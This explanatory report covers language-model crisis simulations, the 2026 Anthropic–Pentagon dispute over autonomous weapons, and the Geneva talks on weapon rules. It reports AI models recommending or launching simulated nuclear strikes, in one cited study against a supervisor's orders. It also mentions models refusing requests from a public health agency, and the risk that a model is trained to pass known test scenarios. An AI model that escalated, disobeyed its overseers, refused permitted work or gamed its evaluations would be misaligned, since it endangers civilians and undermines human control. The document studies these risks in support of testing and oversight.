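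Rivals will not hand over their software, which is the main obstacle to testing how opposing systems interact. An army could instead test its drones against stand-ins that range from cautious to aggressive, and check that the drones do not start a runaway exchange with any of them. Passing this test would be a useful condition for release, although the real enemy might behave like none of the stand-ins. Systems that give broader military advice are harder to check. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), no method yet exists to verify whether an advanced AI model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

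Real encounters would be a third source of evidence. The nuclear paper proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. The proposed agreement would give countries a forum for sharing information about the machine-learning systems they deploy. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want governments to go further and publish detailed reports on their weapons' capabilities, deployments and results.

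As with false engagements, the records would have to include uneventful encounters. If two navies' drone boats met 2,000 times in a year and came close to firing four times, researchers could estimate a near-miss rate of 1 in 500 and see whether it changed after a software update. But governments have good reason to hide such data, because an enemy that learns which faults make a drone boat fire by mistake may also learn how to provoke it.

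## Crisis simulations played by language models

Wargames with enough human players to measure escalation are expensive, so some researchers want to replace the players with language models, which generate text in reply to a written prompt. Others want to know how the models themselves behave, because armies have begun to ask them for advice. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a hypothetical staff officer who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack.

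### Eight nations and 27 actions

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one model play eight nations at once. The nations were named after colours and had goals loosely based on those of real countries. Red, for example, did not accept Pink's independence. On each of 14 simulated days, the model wrote private reasoning for each nation and then chose up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. It could also send messages. A second model summarised the consequences, and the summary was added to the next day's prompt. The researchers tested five models, running ten games with each model in each of three scenarios. One scenario began with an invasion, one with a cyberattack, and the neutral one with no incident.

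Each action earned points for severity: −2 for de-escalation such as peace talks, 0 for waiting or sending a message, 4 for posturing such as forming an alliance, 12 for non-violent escalation such as a cyberattack, 28 for violence such as an invasion, and 60 for a nuclear strike. A nation that negotiated a trade agreement (−2), formed an alliance (4) and launched a cyberattack (12) on the same day would score 14. The *escalation score* is the average of all the nations' scores.

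All five models scored above zero from the first day, and none showed a significant decline over the two weeks. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's score rose from about 10 points to 26. Scores in some games rose by more than half in a single day, with no pattern that the researchers could predict. Four of the models had been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, and they rarely or never launched nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, which lacked that training, launched them in about 7% of its actions and ended its explanation for one attack with "We have it! Let's use it."

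A score above zero is weak evidence of aggression, because 19 of the 27 actions have positive scores and it takes two rounds of peace talks to offset the points from one alliance. A player who picked three actions a day at random would average about 36 points, more than any of the models. The nuclear strikes and the sudden jumps in score are more worrying than the positive scores themselves.

### How the weights change the ranking

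A game has 112 nation-days (8 nations × 14 days). In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5 launched an average of 1.2 nuclear strikes per game, which added only 0.6 points (1.2 × 60 ÷ 112) to its average score of 20.9. Most of its score came from milder actions. The last column of this table recalculates the neutral-scenario scores, counting only violent and nuclear actions.

| Model | Violent actions per game | Nuclear strikes per game | Published score | Violent and nuclear actions only |
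|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 11.4 | 1.2 | 20.9 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4-Base | 16.3 | 20.4 | 19.1 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 4.8 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 | 6.0 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 1.7 |

By the published score, GPT-3.5 is more escalatory than GPT-4-Base, even though GPT-4-Base launched 17 times as many nuclear strikes. Llama 2 scores as the calmest of the five models, and GPT-4 scores more than twice as high as Llama 2, although GPT-4 took no violent action. If only violence is counted, GPT-4-Base is by far the most escalatory and GPT-4 is the calmest. Someone worried about arms races might still prefer the original weights, because posturing matters in them. Rivera and colleagues published the counts as well as the scores and also tried two other sets of weights, so readers can check how the weights change the ranking.

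### How the wording changes the score

Elbaum and Panter repeated the neutral scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B, which averaged 6.4 points. They then changed the request for private reasoning to ask about "de-escalation strategies to reduce risk". This added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, but the average fell to 2.8 and the nuclear strikes stopped. Reducing the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 1 to almost 0 cut the score to 3.3.

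They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature because users can easily control escalation. But if 50 words in a prompt can halve the escalation score, a different 50 might double it, so a test result applies only to a model with a particular prompt. They also did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored best.

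Rivera and colleagues tried seven changes of wording on three of their models, including a statement that the game was purely a simulation and a warning that a nuclear strike would shut the model down permanently. None significantly changed a model's average score, though GPT-3.5 took fewer violent and nuclear actions when its nations had no goals.

### Models against experts

None of this shows whether people would have done better. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise the American president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon to defend warships. They then learned that the president had used the weapon and that it had misfired, causing casualties among a Chinese maritime militia. The teams had to plan a response. Three models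 played the same game by writing out discussions among six imaginary experts.

The game offered 21 actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the human teams did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9, though the study may have been too small to detect some differences. All three models were more inclined than people to hold fire until fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more inclined to let the AI weapon do the targeting. When the researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing, including avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often.

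The models were poor stand-ins for particular people, which matters because the course of a real crisis may depend on who makes the decisions. It made no significant difference whether the prompt described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, and the simulated experts hardly ever disagreed.

The researchers told some human teams that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was less accurate, but this had no significant effect on what the teams recommended. If real commanders respond the same way, lower error rates may not change how they use an autonomous weapon.

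### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models against each other in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers based on the Cold War rivals of around 1960. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne ranked these on a scale from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the verbal descriptions.

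Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model chose it only once. The other two cases resulted from a rule that gave any nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of becoming more severe. The opponent could not tell this accidental escalation from a deliberate choice. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes. No model chose any of the eight concessions available.

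The most useful finding is that GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of the six without. A tester who had run only open-ended games would have considered it restrained. However, the games with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Running each story with and without a deadline would do so.

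The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that escalated and never conceded may therefore have been playing well. The 95% figure may also be too high, because it seems to count every action rated 450 or more. That would include threats against cities, rated 850, even if nobody had used a nuclear weapon.

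### Asking the same question five times

The largest study so far uses single questions instead of games. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, published in August by CSIS and the company Scale AI, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences to raise the pressure. They put each of the resulting 9,514 prompts to eight models five times, shuffling the options each time, and collected about 380,000 answers.

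In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended a strike in less than 2% of its answers.

Part of the gap between this result and Payne's 95% arises because Payne's figure counts whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions each. With a 2% chance of a strike at each decision, 47% of games that long would include at least one (1 − 0.98³¹). The rules and stories of Payne's games probably account for much of the remaining gap.

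The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also recommended nuclear strikes most often.

The models' nuclear recommendations varied more with the country they were advising than with added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. Models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. The added sentences raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and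 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

The list of options can make a model look more hostile than it is. In the arms control scenarios, where the only choices were to cooperate or not, GLM and Gemini chose not to cooperate about 70% of the time. When the researchers reran a few of these prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option, the eight models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. In the escalation scenarios, they chose it in 12 of 64 answers.

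### What the results apply to

These experiments provide almost no evidence about an autonomous weapon's targeting software. A drone's image-recognition program labels shapes in a video and has no diplomatic options to choose from. Mistaking a bus for a tank and recommending a nuclear threat are different faults that need separate tests. The experiments are relevant to systems that advise leaders or help commanders plan. Such systems could make a war more likely even if every weapon worked perfectly.

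Nobody dies in a simulation, and Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. This is a strong objection to using models as substitutes for human leaders, but a weaker one to using them to study how an AI adviser behaves, because a deployed one would lack that fear too. A model might still answer differently if its prompt resembles a game. Telling models that they were in a simulation made little difference in 2024, but they may already have been treating the original prompt as a game.

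Most of the researchers make modest claims. Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, and *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) says its primary aim is not to claim that models mirror human leaders or states. Jensen and colleagues defend multiple-choice questions because they let researchers change one thing at a time, and because military planners also give leaders a set of options to compare.

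Payne also responds to the criticism that the Cold War setting primed the models to copy Cold War behaviour instead of reasoning for themselves. Payne argues that the models behaved very differently from each other in the same setting, and that copying the Cold War would have meant careful crisis management that stopped short of nuclear use. The differences between the models show that the setting did not determine everything. But all three models crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in most of their games, and the alarming stories or the rules could explain this shared behaviour.

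In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six models' choices with people's in four simulations of real crises. The choices were similar at first but diverged in later rounds, so a short test could make a model seem more human than it is. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares eight models' behaviour with that of real governments in territorial disputes involving superpowers from 1945 to 2015.

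Results also go out of date quickly, and developers have already replaced the models in Payne's games with newer ones. The general concern has outlasted the figures for any one model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a 2025 study of 12 models, more recent than Rivera's, in which some models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders and better reasoning did not solve the problem.

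### A screen for systems that advise commanders

These results go out of date quickly, but the tests are easy to repeat. A computer can put thousands of questions to a new version of a model overnight, whereas repeating 3,000 test flights after every software update is impractical. A release criterion could therefore require an advisory system to pass these tests before an army first uses it and again after every change. Most proposed pauses on autonomous weapons would not cover advisory systems, but the definition that Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose would. They also warn that models advising commanders may drift over time in ways their operators cannot detect, which is a reason to repeat the tests even without an update.

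Suppose the criterion is that the system must not recommend firing first when nobody has attacked. Testers write 76 scenarios and run each 50 times, and the system never fails in 3,800 answers. As with repeated passes over the same ten trucks, repeated runs add little evidence about new cases, so testing 76 scenarios rules out only a failure rate above about 4% among new ones. More scenarios would therefore be more useful than more runs.

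The testers should examine the complete system, with the army's prompt and documents, because Jensen and colleagues expect it to behave differently from the basic model. They should vary the deadline and the country, and report violent recommendations separately instead of averaging them with alliances and trade talks. They should keep some scenarios secret, or a developer could train a model to pass. The screen should include cases in which experts agree that a firm response is justified, since otherwise a system that always recommended doing nothing would pass. Collecting those expert answers would also provide a human baseline, which Jensen and colleagues lack.

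A system that fails should not advise anyone in a crisis, but one that passes could still do harm if officers misread its advice or stop thinking for themselves. To test for this, researchers could give the system to half of the teams in an experiment and compare how often teams with and without it recommend an attack. This would again take hundreds of people, but only systems that had already passed the first test would need it.

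## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the American company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its language model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons because it considered current models too unreliable. The refusal was in effect a pause imposed by a supplier. It covered only Anthropic's models, allowed research to continue, and had no end date or published criterion for lifting it.

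### The contract and the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the lawsuits over the dispute, the terms of use for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", but by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not see what the Pentagon did with the model. At first the Pentagon did not treat the terms as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance while they were in force, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

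That autumn, while the two sides were discussing a wider deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

For three months Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael called the company's guardrails "just not workable" and wrote that the Pentagon does not distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). That seems to rule out a compromise that allowed Claude in missile defences but not in weapons that search for targets on land.

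Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

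### "Not reliable enough"

Amodei refused on 26 February, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make these systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. He added that fully autonomous weapons need oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist.

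Amodei's public statement did not name a test, an error rate or any result that would change Anthropic's position. Readers could not tell whether Claude picked the wrong target one time in ten or one time in 10,000, or what error rate would be acceptable. The company may have been more specific in private, since the court describes a January email in which Amodei explained the proposed guardrails in detail and based them on the models' "edge cases, and failure modes".

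A good test result might not have ended this pause anyway. In remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), Amodei said that AI models have a "basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved, and raised oversight as a further question. Trials could show that a model had become predictable, but not that anyone was properly supervising an army of machines. Amodei defended the surveillance limit on different grounds, arguing that the law had not caught up with what AI can do with Americans' data, so removing that limit would take legislation rather than better software.

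Some outside evidence on reliability appeared in November. The start-up Vals gave several companies' models satellite photographs of the area around the school in Minab and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials, more often than any other model tested, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. Anthropic called the results unacceptable and repeated that current systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

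The result supports Anthropic's claim, but it is not an error rate for a weapon. Repeated trials on one school are weak evidence about other buildings, and this school stood beside a real military base. The reported figures also include no human baseline. An analyst with only the same photographs might have made the same mistake, though probably not 69% of the time, since the photographs showed a wall between the school and the base.

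### The Pentagon's answer

The Pentagon argued that the government, not a company, decides how to use the technology and needs no limit beyond the law. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Michael made this argument in private. In public, he accused Amodei of wanting to personally control the US military. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations.

American policy prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, so the word "lawful" excludes less than it might seem to. But Directive 3000.09, whose revision is overdue, still requires realistic tests before troops receive such a weapon. The Pentagon could have replied that Claude would not control any weapon until it had passed these tests. That would have been a good answer if the Pentagon had also published the highest error rate that counts as passing.

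Michael also had a practical worry. Until recently, Claude was the only AI model the government had authorised for classified work, and he told Fortune (2026) that he feared "some refusal" in the middle of an operation would put troops at risk. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude did refuse some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency.

The Pentagon could have measured this risk itself. Before using a new version of Claude, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it on prompts that mimic real tasks and compare its answers with people's. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. Once installed, a model does not change by itself, and the court found that Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. As with test flights, if the model answered 3,000 varied military requests without a refusal, that would suggest a refusal rate below 1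 in 1,000 for similar requests.

### The ban and the lawsuits

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that already relied on it, like the Pentagon, up to six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal letter arrived on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about a draft contract and written, "I think we are very close here."

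Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The courts reached opposite results, partly because the laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | First law (section 3252) | Second law (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
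| Court | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Designation unlawful (27 August) | Designation lawful, by 2 to 1 (25 September) |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She thought the March email and the talk of forcing Anthropic to supply Claude were hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The appeals court saw a contract dispute rather than retaliation. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive, as The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces restrictions it dislikes, even lawful ones applied in good faith.

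If the appeals ruling stands, other suppliers will probably hesitate to impose a pause of their own. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court appears not to have decided by early December. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

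Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" and that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits Anthropic says it insisted on, so either he was describing older terms or the two sides still disagree about what the limits cover.

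### What other companies agreed to

Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and xAI reportedly accepted the "any lawful use" terms, according to The Verge Today's *Ai vs the pentagon killer robots mass surveillance and red lines* (2026).

OpenAI gives a different impression of its own terms. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a July statement in which OpenAI said that its Pentagon contracts allow no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", for mass domestic surveillance or for high-stakes automated decisions. Both accounts could be accurate if the contracts forbid only what the law or Pentagon policy already forbids, but that would be a much weaker promise than the one Anthropic wanted.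 If the contracts ban these uses outright, OpenAI obtained nearly the same terms that Michael had called unworkable. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to employees, but he was not a neutral observer.

Even a flat ban would depend on what "direct" means. A model might rank 50 vehicles by military importance, and other software might then send drones to attack the top ten. OpenAI could call this directing the drones, while the Pentagon could say the model only supplied information.

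A supplier's pause therefore delays an army only until it finds another supplier, and Hegseth allowed six months to find one. Anthropic's pause also left Claude available for attacks that a person approves. The Pentagon used Claude to support operations in Iran even after the talks collapsed. Four human rights and technology groups told the San Francisco court that limiting only full autonomy does not address the danger that semi-autonomous targeting poses to civilians (Abolitionist Law Center's *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026)).

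### No measure, no threshold and no judge

The dispute was partly about how often Claude would attack the wrong target, but neither side publicly proposed a way to measure this. Anyone measuring it would first have to specify the task, because Claude could be good at one task and bad at another. For example, it might pick targets out of a drone's video, or it might assign drones to targets that other software had found.

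Suppose the two sides had agreed on the first job and tested Claude on 6,000 varied clips of civilian vehicles, and it had marked 6 of them, or 1 in 1,000, as targets. If Anthropic's threshold was 1 in 10,000 and the Pentagon's was 1 in 100, they would still have disagreed, but about how much risk to accept, not how well Claude works. The public could then have judged which threshold was more reasonable. The research Anthropic offered could have started with such a trial.

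Neither side would have been a good judge of the results. Anthropic knows its models but cannot see how the Pentagon uses them, and The Philadelphia Inquirer points out that the company's stance could help it recruit idealistic engineers. Directive 3000.09 makes Michael's office responsible for overseeing risk thresholds, so he was well placed to propose one. But he was also the Pentagon's negotiator, and The Next Web reports that his financial disclosures showed he had held stock in xAI.

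According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic denies asking for any approval role. If Michael's account is right, the company's executives would have had to decide during an operation, perhaps within minutes, without an agreed standard.

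The two courts ruled on procurement law, free speech and due process, and neither had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough for a weapon. The Pentagon's operational test office would have been better suited to assess that, but it had lost about half its staff the year before.

### Whether a company should set the limit

The case against Anthropic is mainly about accountability. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about the conduct of war belong to officials who answer to the President and the public. It adds that a supplier that can withhold or restrict an important technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. A general right for suppliers to set such limits would also protect companies with worse motives, such as one that might forbid an army to use its software against a country where it has many customers.

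The argument for Anthropic is that a system's maker has seen it fail more often than anyone else. Amodei told CBS News that "we are the ones who see this technology on the front line" (Pirate Wires). Buyers may also ignore known faults, as the US Army did with the Patriot. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that its ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

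This argument is strong, but it has limits. An outside start-up did not need Anthropic's privileged knowledge to measure how often Claude marked the school in Minab. Knowing how often a system fails also does not qualify a company to decide how many wrongful deaths are acceptable in exchange for a military advantage.

The two arguments conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic never claimed that it could stop the Pentagon from buying another model, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. A company can refuse to sell a product for a job it thinks the product will do badly, and the government can still decide whether to use another product for that job.

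A developer's knowledge of its model's limits would be more useful if it included measurements. A crane manufacturer states the heaviest load its crane can lift, and the buyer can check the tests behind that figure. Anthropic publicly told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but did not say what Claude could do reliably. If it had published an error rate for a specific task, officials who wanted to go ahead would have had to dispute the figure or explain why they accepted the risk.

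## The draft rules negotiated in Geneva

While Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over Anthropic's models, 128 governments were negotiating international rules for autonomous weapons. In September 2026 their experts adopted a set of "elements", points that a future agreement might contain. Earlier drafts required the weapons to be predictable and reliable, but the adopted version does not.

### Consensus among 128 governments

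The talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes the convention as a framework with five protocols, each setting rules for one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to add a sixth protocol.

The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, any deal is therefore likely to reflect the lowest common denominator. The convention's advantage is that the major military powers take part. A treaty without them might be much stricter, but it would not bind the countries that build most of the weapons.

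The experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and worked from a draft that their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September, shows how consensus affected the wording. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" in one paragraph because it sounded like a treaty. In den Bosch thought "should" might weaken duties that states already had, so he removed the whole paragraph. Austria's delegate regretted losing it because it had covered manufacturing, among other things.

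Officially, the group adopted its report the next day, but the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September, after the chair had proposed stopping the clock.

### Which weapons the elements cover

The elements define an autonomous weapon by its capabilities. Before the adoption, In den Bosch put on record that a system's design purpose and primary function do not determine whether it qualifies. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he said, according to the United Nations transcript. A drone that can select its own targets would seem to count even if its maker sells it for last-mile guidance.

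Showing that a drone lacks this capability would require access to its software, and the evidence would soon be out of date because an update could add the capability overnight.

In den Bosch also explained that people have chosen a "specific group of targets" only if the planners determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they only name a class, such as tanks, and the system decides which tanks to attack, the system counts as autonomous. This partly answers Tan's question about the drone swarm that arrives after a tank formation has scattered. The brigade identified a formation, but if the drones cannot tell its tanks from those of another unit, they are in practice attacking a class.

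### How predictability and reliability disappeared

At the start of 2026, some participants complained that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing from the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The ICRC describes a July draft that restored these requirements. It required a weapon's identification, selection and engagement of targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable", and called for tests in realistic and variable environments. It also required explainability and traceability. Traceability roughly means that people can reconstruct what a system did and who was responsible.

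On 3 September, In den Bosch kept these terms but added clarifications, acknowledging that some delegations did not accept them as agreed terms in the law of war or interpret them the same way. Human Rights Watch reports in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) that the adopted version contains none of the four terms, and blames Russia, the United States and other states for weakening the text. The adopted version also omits the earlier references to ethics and to the design and development of the weapons.

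The objection to the terms had some merit, because a reliable weapon is not necessarily a safe one and "predictable" is ambiguous. If a drone consistently makes one false engagement in 100 attacks, a commander can predict about ten in the next 1,000 attacks but not which attacks they will be. One government could reasonably call this weapon predictable and another unpredictable.

The negotiators could have solved this by defining the terms, but they had less than two days left. The word "adequately" also left open how many errors were too many, though the July draft would at least have required governments to defend some answer.

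### What evidence each requirement would need

Each requirement in the drafts could be made measurable, but someone would have to choose a threshold. The table covers the requirements the experts discussed, including those they later dropped.

| Requirement | Evidence that it is met | Threshold to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Trials in which operators try to stop wrong attacks | Share they must stop in time |
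| Predictability | Forecasts written before trials, compared with the results | Share of attacks forecast correctly |
| Reliability | Results of all trials, including failures | Highest failure rate |
| Realistic testing | Test plan, conditions and software version | Number of trials in each condition |
| Understanding | Operators' predictions in unfamiliar situations | Lowest passing score |
| Limits on time and place | Attempts to make the weapon exceed them, for example by jamming | Highest rate of violations |
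| Limits on targets | The stored target profile and records of false engagements | Highest false-engagement rate |
| Less automation bias | Operators' responses to planted errors | Share of errors they may accept |

The army that owns the weapon, or its supplier, would hold nearly all of this evidence. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that nothing in the report requires states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. Outsiders could still learn a lot without these if an army let them test the finished weapon or observe the army's own tests.

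A week after the adoption, France's delegate listed subjects that still needed work, including the technical characteristics of tests and the legal review of modified systems. Reviewing modified systems matters especially for learned software. In the 3 September draft, In den Bosch used "material" for changes to a weapon because he found terms like "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous. But "material" is hardly clearer and, like "substantially differ" in the American directive, doesn't specify when a series of small updates needs a new review. A measurable rule could require one whenever the new version gives a different answer on more than, say, 1% of a fixed set of difficult pictures.

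### Human control, direct or indirect

Every government at the talks could accept the principle of human control, partly because each could read it differently. According to the United Nations transcript of the September meeting that prepared for the November conference, Italy's delegate said that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, and Russia's said that states should decide the specific forms of control for themselves. Türkiye had already stated on record that the text does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

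These readings could cover very different weapons. A sailor who watches a naval gun and can stop it has direct control. The crew that sent a drone towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia chose the place and the time. The crew's government could therefore claim indirect control, although nobody could contact the drone after launch.

The July draft contained four specific measures for putting control into practice, and the Red Cross had urged governments to keep that level of detail. Panama's delegate complained that some of this guidance was missing from the final report. The American delegate, by contrast, thought the paragraphs on control and human judgement reflected "critical advances in our collective thinking".

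A trial could show whether a supervisor can actually control a weapon. Suppose testers plant 100 wrong targets in a simulator. Operators who have 20 seconds to react stop 80 of the attacks, but those who have 5 seconds stop only 15. Both groups have a button that stops the weapon, so both setups would meet a rule that required only the button.

### Who has to understand the weapon

The elements still require people to be able to understand a weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances. In den Bosch changed this requirement slightly on 3 September because, he said, understanding is difficult to ensure. The revised text required only that the weapon "can be understood".

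The difference could be large in practice. Suppose testers show people 50 new scenes and ask what a drone will attack in each. The engineers who built the drone get 45 right, but the soldiers who will use it get only 20. The soldiers would then be launching a drone that can be understood but that they do not understand. A stricter rule would require them to reach a set score on the test.

Stop Killer Robots argued in March that an adequate understanding of a system's effects depends on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. If so, the experts kept the requirement for understanding but deleted most of the properties it depends on. The campaign's argument seems mostly right, although users can understand an unreliable weapon well. A soldier who knows that a crude rocket lands within 200 metres of its target only half the time understands its effects well enough to keep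 it away from a village.

### Why limits on time need an error rate

In 2023 the same group of experts had already said that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. Limits on duration and area are probably the easiest to test, but it is hard to decide how long an operation should last and how large an area it should cover.

A time limit can partly make up for imperfect software. Suppose a drone passes two civilian vehicles a minute and wrongly attacks one in 1,000. In a ten-minute flight it passes 20, and the chance that it wrongly attacks at least one is about 2%. If it circles for five hours, it passes 600, and the chance rises to about 45% (1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰).

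A commander who wants to keep the risk below 2% therefore needs to know the error rate. If the rate were one in 10,000, the same drone could fly for about 100 minutes. Under a rule that limits time but does not require measuring reliability, the commander has to guess how long the drone can fly without exceeding that risk.

The calculation also assumes that the drone stays within its limits. A drone that can extend its own search when it finds nothing could fly for five hours instead of ten minutes. France's delegate listed limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters among the unfinished subjects.

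### What the Red Cross would ban

The July draft lacked a ban on weapons that target people, one of two bans the ICRC had proposed. In August the ICRC supplied wording for it, which would prohibit weapons that can be triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, as well as those with a target profile that represents people.

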